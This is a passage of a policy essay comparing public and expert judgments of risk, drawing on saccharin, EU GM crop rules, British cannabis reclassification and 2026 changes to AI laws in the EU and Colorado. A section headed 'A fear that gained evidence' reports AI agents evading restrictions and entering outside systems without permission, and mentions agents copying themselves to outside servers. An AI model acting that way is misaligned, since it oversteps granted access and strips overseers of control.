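Death statistics worked well for Lichtenstein and colleagues because almost every death leads to a certificate that lists a cause. Harm from AI has no similar record. The AI Incident Database, a well-known public collection, relies heavily on news reports. Journalists soon notice a fake video of a politician, but a student whom software graded too low or a job applicant whom it rejected may never learn that software was responsible.

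News-based records therefore miss many harms, some kinds more than others. They may also make public opinion look more accurate than it is. If people worry about the harms they read about, and researchers count the harms that newspapers report, the public's worries will match the researchers' counts even when both leave out the most common harm.

Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose a complaints register lists 120 students whom a grader wrongly failed, a separate audit finds 80, and 16 are on both lists. The register contains a fifth of the students the audit found, so it probably contains about a fifth of all cases. That suggests a total of about 600, although the two searches together found only 184. If obvious errors are more likely to appear on both lists, the true total is higher.

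No such method works for a disaster that hasn't happened. In a 1991 EPA Journal article, the philosopher Mark Sagoff compared terrorism with lightning. In the three most recent years of FBI statistics, terrorist attacks had killed or injured nobody in the United States, while lightning had killed more than 200 people. Sagoff argued that people rightly care about more than the number of deaths, but the figures also turned out to be a poor guide to the danger. In 2001 terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in one day, more than lightning would have killed in 40 years at the earlier rate.

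The EPA Science Advisory Board recommended treating some widespread and long-lasting problems as relatively high risks even when the data were incomplete, and compared early action to paying an insurance premium. Applied to AI, this reasoning would justify some duties for developers of the most capable models before a disaster happens. But insurance can cost more than it is worth, so the same reasoning wouldn't justify treating every imaginable disaster as likely.

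### A fear that gained evidence

In 2026, leading AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had worked around restrictions, and that some had entered outside computer systems without permission. Critics had long dismissed the fear that AI systems might escape human control as speculation, but these were real cases of agents evading the limits placed on them.

The incidents provide less evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose someone had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that agents would ever evade their limits in this way, and a 1 per cent chance that this would eventually lead to catastrophe if it happened. Now that it has happened, the combined probability rises from 0.2 per cent to 1 per cent. But the 1 per cent estimate is still mostly a guess. It should perhaps fall if people noticed the incidents quickly and stopped them easily, and it should rise if some went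 unnoticed for months.

The disclosures also do not give a rate. Twenty incidents would be one in 50,000 if the agents ran a million tasks, but one in 500 million if they ran ten billion. The companies decided for themselves what to look for, so a developer that monitors its agents closely may report more incidents than one with worse agents and poor monitoring.

The incidents weaken one argument for ignoring the public, which is that a worry without a record of harm must be a mistake. They do not show that the public was right. Three-quarters of Britons were already concerned in December 2025 that AI could threaten humanity, but the incidents fall far short of such a threat, and some people may have been worried for bad reasons, such as a film. Judging a ranking also means counting both the feared harms that never happened and the harms nobody worried about.

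### Data that would settle the point

A proper test would collect estimates before the harm occurs. Researchers would choose perhaps 50 uses of AI, including some that no law lists and some that people name when asked an open question. They would ask a random sample of the public and a group of experts to estimate how many of every 100,000 people affected by each use will suffer serious harm in the next three years. They would ask about severity separately, since judgments of severity depend more on values.

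They would then measure the harm by auditing random samples of decisions and following up with the people affected. Each use would need a large sample. If one system wrongly harms one person in 1,000 and another harms one in 2,000, checking 20,000 decisions by each would find about 20 cases for the first and 10 for the second, a difference that could still be due to chance. With 100,000 decisions each, the counts would be about 100 and 50, enough to show which system harms people more often.

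The EU's duties for high-risk AI will not apply to exam-grading software until December 2027, although other laws already do. Researchers could estimate how much harm the duties prevent by measuring the software's errors before and after that date. They would need similar figures from a country without such duties, because the software will probably improve anyway.

With these results, researchers could compare the public's ranking, the experts' ranking and the law's tiers with the harm they had measured. If the public's ranking predicted harm as well as the tiers did, regulators could no longer treat the public's disagreement with the tiers as a mistake. If the experts' ranking did much better, and the public's mistakes mostly concerned harms that had been in the news, regulators would have good reason to leave estimating how often harms occur to experts. The public could still have a say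 in how bad each harm is and who should bear it.

For catastrophic risks, researchers could ask both groups to forecast smaller events that might precede a disaster, such as whether a developer will report within a year that an agent copied itself to an outside server. They could score each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a person who gave it 80 per cent would score 0.04, and one who gave it 30 per cent would score 0.49. Average scores over many questions would show which group forecasts these events more accurately, though that group could still be wrong about whether they lead to catastrophe.

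## How disputes over saccharin, GM crops and cannabis changed the rules

Lawmakers usually have to settle arguments about a legal category long before anyone has data that good, as they did over saccharin in the United States, genetically modified (GM) crops in the European Union and cannabis in Britain. American consumers thought the saccharin law was too strict, while most Europeans wanted GM food treated more strictly than official scientific advice supported. British drug law is the closest precedent for AI risk tiers, because it sorts drugs into three classes by harm, and ministers moved cannabis down a class and then back up.

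### Saccharin and the letters to Congress

In March 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because it had caused bladder cancer in rats. The Delaney clause, in force since 1958, left the agency little choice. It bars any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk and however useful the additive. In the AI Act's terms, the clause works like a prohibited tier without exceptions.

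Researchers feed rats huge doses of a suspected carcinogen because a small test at ordinary doses would probably miss the risk. This weakens an objection from opponents of the saccharin ban, who, American Heritage recounts, pointed to the rats' diet, which was 5 per cent saccharin, the equivalent of 800 cans of diet soda a day. *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney* (Park, 1977) cites an FDA estimate that saccharin could cause 1,200 cases of bladder cancer a year. For a population of about 220 million, that is a risk of roughly 1 in 2,600 over a 70-year life. If rats faced the same risk at ordinary doses, a test on 100 of them would have less than a 4 per cent chance of producing even one extra tumour. But researchers who use huge doses have to guess how far the effect shrinks at ordinary ones, so nobody could reliably estimate the human risk at the time.

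The public reaction was fierce. Time reported that in some congressional offices, saccharin accounted for two of every three letters and phone calls from constituents in a single week. These constituents were self-selected and may not have represented most Americans. They also did not necessarily think saccharin was safe. A diabetic could accept the FDA's risk estimate, which comes to about 1 in 180,000 a year for the average American, and still want to keep the sweetener.

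Companies objected too. Viewers of *Saacharin*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report discussion of the ban, heard that the makers of Sweet'N Low expected to lay off 700 workers. The diet-food industry also had a lobby, the Calorie Control Council.

In April the FDA offered to allow saccharin as tablets or powder, though not in prepared food and drinks. That November, US Congress' *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977) stopped the FDA from imposing the ban for 18 months, ordered more research and required warning labels, which in effect moved saccharin from a prohibited tier to a transparency tier. One health official told The Harvard Crimson (1977) that the FDA was probably right about the ban, but he didn't oppose the delay because it would give people time to learn about the subject. Congress kept extending the delay and had blocked the ban for seven years by the time Reason published *Sweet Truth*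 (1984).

Congress made an exception for saccharin but left the Delaney clause unchanged. A Senate aide told Time that members dreaded "voting how much cancer is to be allowed in food". The clause still applies to food additives, and in January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3.

Keeping saccharin on the market seems to have done no great harm. Later research found that high doses cause tumours in rats through a process that doesn't seem to occur in people. The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991, and a law signed in December 2000 ended the warning label, according to Food Engineering. But *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, from the American consumer group CSPI, quotes scientists who pointed to a National Cancer Institute study that had linked artificial sweeteners to bladder cancer.

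But Congress didn't have the later research in 1977. If the FDA's estimate had been right, 23 more years on the market would have caused about 27,600 cancers. The good outcome therefore doesn't show that consumers had judged the risk better than the agency. It is unclear whether the reversal made people trust the FDA more, because their representatives had listened, or less, because the agency had tried to ban something that stayed on sale.

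### GM crops and the right to refuse them

EU law defines a genetically modified organism by how it was made. If its genes were altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination, nobody may grow or sell it without a risk assessment and an authorisation, even if it closely resembles a conventional plant.

Large shipments of GM soya first reached Europe in 1996, a few months after the British announcement about BSE. Environmental groups protested, and supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products. EU governments stopped approving new GM crops in late 1998, and in June 1999 five of them said they would block further approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing.

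In a 2001 Eurobarometer survey, about 71 per cent of people said they did not want GM food, and about 95 per cent wanted the right to choose. The new rules did more to give people that choice than to keep GM food off the market. A directive in 2001 tightened the assessment and monitoring of GM crops. Two regulations in 2003 required companies to trace GM ingredients and label food that contained them, apart from accidental traces of up to 0.9 per cent of an ingredient. Approvals resumed in 2004.

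By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that several member states had banned particular crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU was entitled to require approval.

Many European governments still didn't want the crops grown in their countries. Since 2015, a member state has been able to ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, as long as those reasons don't conflict with the EU's assessment of environmental risk. Seventeen of the 28 member states soon opted out for their whole territory. The rule let governments act on public opposition without calling a crop dangerous. Someone who wants tiers to follow assessed harm might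 still dislike the result, but it doesn't require anyone to distort the official risk assessment.

The EU has now relaxed the rules for some newer crops. Gene editing lets breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the existing law on GM organisms covered gene-edited plants, and breeders and many scientists pressed for a change. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. The regulation divides plants made with these "new genomic techniques" into two categories.

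Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities verify this, the law treats them like any other plant. Plants with more extensive changes fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, a copy of the European Parliament's announcement, adds that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't be in category 1, an exclusion Parliament requested. The new rules apply two years after they enter into force, so the old ones remain in use until 2028.

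Even then, much of the earlier compromise will survive. Countries may still forbid the cultivation of category 2 plants, and organic farmers may not use either category, according to *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* by ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, acknowledges in *Review 606* that industry has not managed to roll back the restrictions on older GM crops.

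The reform is weak evidence that Europeans have changed their minds, because farmers and food companies had asked for it. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that a coalition of 30 agri-food organisations welcomed its adoption after more than eight years of negotiation. The exclusion of herbicide-tolerant plants suggests that lawmakers still expected opposition to the kind of crop that started the dispute.

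There is little evidence that the European restrictions made food safer. Researchers have not linked approved GM foods to illness, even in countries where people have eaten them for decades. European livestock also eat large amounts of imported GM soya, and their meat needs no label. As for trust, British concern about GM food fell between 2000 and 2002, so the labelling regulations of 2003 can't explain the fall.

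### How cannabis changed class twice

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 put illegal drugs into Class A, B or C according to how harmful they are, and the class sets the maximum penalties. In 2008, possession carried up to seven years in prison for a Class A drug, five for Class B and two for Class C. Ministers must consult an expert council before they reclassify a drug, but they don't have to follow its advice.

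The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (2002) called cannabis's Class B classification disproportionate to the drug's toxicity. The government accepted the advice and moved cannabis to Class C in January 2004. Three and a half years later, after newspapers and politicians had warned about a stronger form known as skunk, the home secretary asked the council to look again at the classification because of "real public concern" about mental health.

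In *Cannabis* (2008), the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs recommended keeping cannabis in Class C. Most members thought it probably played a modest part in causing psychotic illness. They cited an estimate that about 5,000 young men would have to be kept from using cannabis to prevent one case of schizophrenia. Use had also fallen after the move to Class C, with the share of people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who had taken cannabis in the past year dropping from 10.8 per cent in 2003/04 to 8.2 per cent in 2006/07.

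The council could legally consider only harm to individuals and society, not public opinion or the message people might take from a drug's class. It still commissioned a poll of 1,003 people in January 2008, because many witnesses had claimed the public was confused about whether cannabis was legal. Only 4 per cent thought it was legal. The pollsters also asked which class cannabis should be in and, separately, what the maximum penalty for possession should be.

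| Class and its maximum penalty for possession | Wanted this class | Wanted this penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class A, seven years | 32% | 11% |
| Class B, five years | 26% | 13% |
| Class C, two years | 18% | 41% |
| No penalty | Not offered | 27% |

Although 58 per cent of respondents wanted cannabis in a higher class, only 24 per cent wanted a higher penalty. At least 34 per cent, more than half of those who favoured a higher class, must therefore have wanted the class to go up and the penalty to stay the same or fall. The council called this inconsistent, since a higher penalty for possession was the only legal consequence of moving cannabis to Class B. But most people don't know what the classes do. Respondents may have taken "Class A" to mean "very dangerous", in which case they were judging the drug, not asking for more people to be imprisoned. Someone who says that an AI system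 belongs in a "high-risk" tier may likewise have no view on whether its maker should keep technical documentation.

A government consultation the previous year had produced a very different result. Of the 639 people and organisations that answered its questions on cannabis, 44 per cent wanted to keep it in Class C, 19 per cent wanted Class B and 19 per cent wanted to legalise it. The council sensibly gave more weight to the poll. However, the Daily Telegraph's *Public Relaxed on the Use of Cannabis* (2006) had reported an earlier survey in which most people would accept either decriminalising personal use or cutting the penalty to the level of a parking fine.

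Jacqui Smith, the home secretary, rejected the council's advice in May 2008. In her statement to Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *Cannabis* (2008), she mentioned the 58 per cent but not the answers on penalties. Her stated reasons were public perception, police priorities, the spread of skunk and uncertainty about its long-term effects. Some MPs blamed the *Daily Mail*. According to the New Law Journal's *Cannabis crackdown* (2008), no government had overruled the council for 30 years.

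In the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) Order 2008* (2008), the government did not dispute the council's findings on harm. It argued that ministers should err on the side of caution while the effects of stronger cannabis remained uncertain, and that they could also consider public perceptions. So the disagreement was mostly about what a drug's class is for. The council treated it as a measure of harm, while Smith told MPs that part of its function was to send a message that cannabis is dangerous.

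The change took effect in January 2009. It made less practical difference than the rise in the maximum sentence from two years to five suggests, because most possession cases went to magistrates, who could still impose no more than three months in prison. The maximum fine they could impose rose from £1,000 to £2,500. The Home Office expected the stricter regime to cost £7.1 million a year and couldn't put a value on the benefits.

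It is hard to establish whether moving cannabis from Class C to Class B in 2009 made anyone safer. Use was already falling while the drug was in Class C, so a further fall after 2009 would be weak evidence that the move worked. It could still have helped, since an international review covered by Medical Xpress (2021) found that putting a drug in a stricter category can reduce its use and the harm it does.

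### The dismissal of David Nutt

The damage to trust is easier to see among scientists than among the public. In an October 2009 lecture, David Nutt, a professor of psychopharmacology who chaired the council, said that smoking cannabis carried only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness and criticised the classification of ecstasy. *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009) reports that Alan Johnson, Smith's successor, dismissed Nutt within days. Johnson wrote that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy".

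Five members of the council resigned over the dismissal, according to a press report reposted by CannabisNI. Times Higher Education's *Government seeks to patch up relations with scientists* (2009) reports that 28 senior scientists drew up principles for the treatment of independent advice, and that the science minister promised to work with them.

Johnson was right that an adviser who campaigns against a policy can make it hard for people to know what the rules are. But the government had already published the council's disagreement in full. Removing Nutt as the council's chair for repeating the argument gave other experts a reason to keep quiet, and the BSE inquiry had warned only nine years earlier about advisers who soften their conclusions. The government could have kept both Nutt and cannabis's Class B status by saying that ministers had considered more than harm.

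### One harm score for 20 drugs

After his dismissal, Nutt set up an independent committee of drug experts. In a one-day workshop in June 2010, they scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm, nine to users and seven to other people. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) reported the results in *The Lancet*.

For each kind of harm, the experts gave 100 points to the worst drug and scored the others in proportion. They then weighted each of the 16 scales according to how big the difference between 0 and 100 was and how much they cared about it. Adding up the weighted scores gave each drug a total out of 100. Alcohol came first with 72, ahead of heroin (55) and crack cocaine (54). Cannabis scored 20, and ecstasy, a Class A drug, scored 9.

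The correlation between these scores and the legal classes was 0.04, largely because alcohol is legal but has the highest score. People often quote this figure as proof that the classes have nothing to do with harm. Counting Class A as 3, Class B as 2, Class C as 1 and uncontrolled drugs as 0 gives almost the same correlation, 0.03, but leaving out alcohol raises it to about 0.35. That is still weak, partly because ecstasy, LSD and magic mushrooms are in Class A with some of the lowest scores.

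The order at the top also depends on the weight given to harm to other people, which the experts set at 54 per cent of the total. The last column of this table shows the scores if harm to users made up 75 per cent of the weight.

| Drug | Points for harm to users | Points for harm to others | Published total | Total with 75% of the weight on users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 | 64 |
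| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 | 65 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 | 68 |

Nutt and colleagues tested such changes and found that only large ones altered the top places. Crack overtakes alcohol when harm to users gets nearly 70 per cent of the weight. They also compared their lethality scores for five drugs with fatality statistics and found a correlation of at least 0.98. However, the weights cannot be checked against data, because they express how much people care about each harm. The researchers planned to repeat the weighting with members of the public, which would include public values in the ranking without asking lay people to estimate death rates.

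Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, objected to the whole idea of ranking drugs by a harm score. One problem is that the score mixes harm to each user with harm to society. Tobacco scores 26 and GHB, a sedative, scores 19, although Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only 50,000 GHB users. Few people would believe that tobacco does only a third more harm to the country than GHB.

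Their more basic objection is that a government decides separately whether to allow or ban each drug, so it needs to know how much harm would change if the law did. Alcohol can be the most harmful drug in Britain and still be a bad candidate for prohibition, as it was in the United States in the 1920s. Using a single harm score as the cut-off would also produce absurd results. Any cut-off between 27 and 54 would ban crack but allow powder cocaine, which people can easily turn into crack. Caulkins and colleagues would show ministers a table with a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one under the present law and one under the proposed law.

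The same limit applies to AI tiers, as it did to the EPA's ranking of environmental problems. But the criticism doesn't justify the existing drug classes, since nobody derived those from such a table either. The mismatch also exists in the United States. In Ohio State University's *US Drug Policy Does Not Align with Experts' Rankings of Drug Harms* (2026), 17 experts rated drugs, and four of the five they considered least harmful were in the strictest legal category.

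### What the revisions had in common

These disputes changed the law perhaps because people stood to lose something they used, organised groups pressed for change, an event forced a decision, and lawmakers had an easy alternative.

| Condition | Saccharin, 1977 | GM crops, 1998–2003 | Cannabis, 2009 | Gene-edited crops, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible personal cost | Dieters and diabetics would lose their only sweetener | Few shoppers lost anything by refusing GM food | Mostly users, who were already breaking the law | Little for shoppers, more for breeders |
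| Organised interests | Diet-food industry | Environmental groups and supermarkets | Police chiefs and some mental health groups | Farm and food organisations |
| Triggering event | The FDA's announcement | GM soya arriving soon after the BSE news | The spread of skunk | The 2018 court ruling |
| Cheap alternative | A warning label | Conventional crops | A higher class with few practical effects | A new category beside the old rules |

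What people personally stand to lose seems to affect whether a rule becomes looser or stricter more than whether it changes at all. When a ban would take away something that millions of people use, they push for a looser rule. When a restriction takes away nothing most people would miss, as with GM food, they can support it even if they are only slightly worried. A ban on a popular chatbot would probably meet the same reaction as the saccharin ban. Most voters would notice no loss from strict requirements for software used to assess welfare claims, although the agencies that use it would object.

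Organised groups were active in every case, sometimes on the losing side, so the presence of a lobby predicts little unless one also knows who opposes it. Biotechnology companies and American farmers had a lot of money at stake in GM crops in the 1990s and still lost. Police chiefs favoured Class B for cannabis, while other organisations argued just as strongly against it.

An easy alternative looks like the strongest of the four, partly because it explains the form each change took. Congress kept the Delaney clause and made an exception for saccharin, the EU kept its older GM rules and added a lighter category, and British ministers reclassified only cannabis. No legislature rewrote its general theory of risk. The legal procedure also mattered. Reclassifying cannabis took one order approved by both houses of Parliament, whereas the reform for gene-edited crops took years of negotiation between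 three EU institutions.

The glyphosate dispute suggests that these conditions aren't enough. It had organised campaigners and a triggering event, yet the EU kept the weedkiller approved. Farmers had no equally cheap substitute, which fits the pattern, but with so few cases it is easy to find an explanation that fits.

### Why famous disputes are a poor sample

Saccharin, GM crops and cannabis are well known because the law changed or nearly did. Historians rarely write about food additives that the public mildly disliked for a year and then forgot.

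Studying only famous disputes can make legal change look far more common than it is. In a made-up example, 10 out of 200 disagreements between the public and regulators lead to a change in the law, and all 10 become famous. Of the 190 that change nothing, only five become famous. A historian who studies the 15 famous disputes will find that two-thirds changed the law, when the true share across all 200 is 5 per cent.

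Similarly, a condition that preceded most rule changes may still lead to change only rarely. If a dramatic event preceded nine of the 10 changes but also occurred in 95 of the 190 disputes that changed nothing, then only nine of the 104 disputes with such an event led to a new rule, or about 9 per cent. That is well above the 1 per cent for disputes without one, so the event does matter, but a regulator who expected every such event to change the law would usually be wrong.

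Coulson and Caulkins (2012) came closer to a fair sample in *Scheduling of Newly Emerging Drugs*. They listed 63 drugs that had emerged since 1971 and recorded how the United Nations and five countries classified each one. They concluded that at most seven of the American decisions, or 11 per cent, might count as errors, and that most criticism concerned a few drugs such as ecstasy. This suggests much less conflict than the cannabis dispute does. However, they judged the decisions by the standards of international drug treaties, which give no weight to the pleasure people get from drugs, and they looked for published criticism instead of asking whether the public agreed.

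A fair study of revision would start with a complete list of decisions, such as every additive or drug that a regulator classified over 20 years. Researchers would need to measure public opinion at the time of each decision and record the four conditions without knowing what happened next. They would then follow every case for the same period, perhaps ten years. If 5 per cent of classifications changed in that time, 63 cases would yield only about three changes. Comparing several conditions would probably take at least 20 changes, which would require about 400 cases.

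Public opinion is the hardest part to reconstruct, because pollsters rarely ask about decisions that nobody is arguing over. AI offers an unusual chance to avoid this problem, because Lima and colleagues have already recorded how people in four countries rated 48 systems, most of them obscure. Researchers could check in ten years which systems had changed tier. If 5 per cent change, they should expect only two or three cases, so they would have to combine their results with similar surveys on other countries' AI laws.

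## What has moved AI risk tiers so far

Lawmakers have moved AI risk tiers without waiting for ten years of evidence. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, and Colorado repealed its high-risk category before it took effect. Several American states passed laws on companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend or partner, while the federal government mostly tried to limit state AI laws. Public worry is a plausible cause of the chatbot laws and the EU's new ban on intimate deepfakes. Polls show little support for the other changes.

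### Late standards and a slower timetable

The EU's changes began in November 2025, when the Commission proposed a package to cut costs by simplifying the EU's digital rules. The high-risk duties would have started only once supporting standards were ready, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026). They would have started no later than 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal contained no new bans.

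Standards set out how a company can meet duties that the Act states only in general terms. For example, the maker of an exam grader has to make it accurate, and a standard could specify how to test and document its accuracy. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August, according to the European Parliament's research service. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

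The European Union's amending regulation kept nearly every system in its tier but delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III systems and by a year for AI in products. In the recitals, the EU attributes the delay to missing standards, the slow appointment of national authorities and the extra costs that would result. It doesn't claim that exam-grading or hiring software turned out to be less dangerous.

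Business groups had asked for a delay, while NGOs and citizens who answered the Commission's call for evidence opposed it. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save companies between €68 million and €204 million. It carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, so nobody weighed that saving against the harm the duties might have prevented. *The AI Omnibus*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, calls the changes political choices. It warns that powerful companies could treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

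Lobbying alone doesn't explain the delay well, though, because the standards were late. Telecoms companies wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were ready, but didn't get this. *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), by the technology trade body DIGITALEUROPE, asked for deeper reform. The Commission had also proposed that companies no longer have to register systems they had themselves exempted from the high-risk tier. Civil society groups and data protection authorities objected, and legislators kept a simplified form of registration, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

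Public opinion explains the delay even less. *Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations* (Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz, 2025) reported a YouGov survey in seven EU countries two weeks before the Commission's proposal. Most respondents thought regulating AI effectively was a greater priority than encouraging its development. Someone could hold that view and still accept a delay, since rules that nobody knows how to follow aren't effective, but nothing in the survey suggests that people were asking for one.

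The delay could affect which systems must comply long after 2027. If a company sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling the same model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. An exam grader that reaches the market in November 2027 could avoid those duties for years, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

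The amendments also weakened one of the few duties that applied in every tier. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must still take measures to support their learning. The Commission had expected its original plan, which dropped the duty on companies altogether, to save them €222.75 million a year, more than the delay would. The change also went against the views of participants in the four-country survey, who had seemed to want some minimum duties for all AI.

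### How Grok brought in a ban

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Within days, users were making realistic sexualised images of real women and girls. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics estimated at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January.

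MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reports that on 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre right to the far left, asked the Commission to ban such apps under the AI Act. The Commission is supposed to review the list of bans every year, but had missed its first deadline the previous August.

Despite the scandal and the letter, the members leading Parliament's work on the bill left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. In *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU*, the Greens/EFA group says it proposed the ban and had to push hard against conservatives. The French and Spanish governments pressed for the ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole bill without it.

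In March the Commission conceded in a letter to a member of Parliament that existing EU law did not ban AI systems capable of making such images. Its spokesperson had called the images "clearly illegal", but a law against an image doesn't necessarily cover the tool that made it. The governments added the ban to their negotiating position that month, and Parliament's committees backed it by 101 votes to 9. Michael McNamara, one of the two members leading the work, called the ban "something that our citizens expect of the co-legislators", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

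Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. One vote covered both the ban and the delay, so we can't tell how many members would have supported either alone. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

In Britain, at least, public support for such a ban predated the scandal. *8 in 10 Brits back ban on AI nudify tools* (2024), from the Christian campaign group CARE, appeared almost two years before the Grok images. During the scandal, YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images say Britons* reported that the British public overwhelmingly thought AI companies should not be allowed to make such images. The four-country survey found no majority for banning any system, but its descriptions left out the systems' harms, whereas the harm of a tool that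 "undresses" people is obvious.

If EU opinion was similar, it can't explain why the EU acted in 2026 and not in 2024. The scandal better explains the timing, because it gave politicians thousands of images and one famous company to point to. It also came when a bill to amend the AI Act was already under consideration. Without that bill, supporters of a ban would have had to persuade the Commission to propose another.

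### A ban narrower than the outrage

An app that its maker advertises for undressing people in photographs falls under the ban because of its purpose. A general image editor falls under the ban only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters on requests and results. The provider can therefore make the editor lawful by adding safeguards, much as it could with a high-risk system.

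The ban also leaves out some of the images that caused the scandal. YouGov described users asking Grok for pictures of women in bikinis and lingerie because the tool refused to produce nude images. The regulation covers realistic images of an identifiable person only if they show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. According to its recitals, it does not affect partly nude images that show neither. The ban therefore does not cover a fake photograph of a colleague in a bikini, although data protection law or the EU's rules for online platforms may still apply.

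Legislators justified the ban by the harm to victims. The recitals mention lasting psychological damage and large-scale abuse, and cite no polls. People who want tiers to follow assessed harm can therefore support the ban as easily as people who want them to follow public opinion, so it is a poor case for deciding between the two views.

### Colorado gives up its high-risk category

Colorado's 2024 law borrowed the EU's design, with risk management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk systems (Priebe and Riley, 2026). Technology companies complained about the cost, and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the law, also had reservations. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state postponed the law from February to June 2026 and that attempts to rewrite it in 2025 failed. Polis convened a working group that included technology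 companies, and on 17 March 2026 the group proposed a much narrower law.

By then Colorado was also under federal pressure. National Law Review (2026) reports that an executive order from President Trump had singled out the state's law as an example of excessive regulation. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), xAI sued on 9 April, arguing that the law was unconstitutionally vague and violated free speech, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A federal court paused enforcement on 27 April. Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit didn't start the repeal, since the working group had published its proposal three weeks before xAI sued, but it may have hurried it.

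The new law has no high-risk category. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the law regulates automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, in fields such as hiring, lending and education. According to LawFuel, the law drops duties including risk management programmes, annual impact assessments and the general duty to take reasonable care against discrimination.

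Suppose a university uses software to mark entrance essays and then rejects an applicant. Under the 2024 law, the university would have had to assess the software's risks in advance. The new law, as described in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), instead requires the university to give notice that it uses the software and to tell the rejected applicant what part the software played, unless an exemption applies. She can have factual errors in her personal data corrected, but not her essay score, because the right to correction doesn't cover scores or opinions. In the AI Act's terms, the software has moved from the high-risk tier to something like the transparency tier, with some added rights after a bad result.

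The rewrite followed several years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and people worried about the burden on companies, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Consumer groups kept some of what they wanted, including human review in some cases. But EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that many of the industries likely to use such software are exempt and that individuals cannot sue. (This EPIC is the Electronic Privacy Information Center, not the Chicago energy institute.)

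National polls show no sign of public demand for lighter duties, and many Americans in the Rutgers survey wanted no AI in hiring or lending decisions. However, few people in Colorado could have had a view on the details of a law that had never applied to anyone.

The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general must adopt detailed rules before then. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 more months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general's office had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. At a hearing on 26 October, consumer and child-safety groups asked for stronger rules.

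Enforcement will probably start after the law takes effect, because the court's pause also covers the replacement law. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court decides on that request. If the state adopted its rules on 20 December, xAI could file as late as 17 January. Even if the court ruled that day, enforcement couldn't start until 31 January, and courts usually take much longer. Individuals can't sue, so nobody else could enforce the law in the meantime.

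### Companion chatbots and the deaths of teenagers

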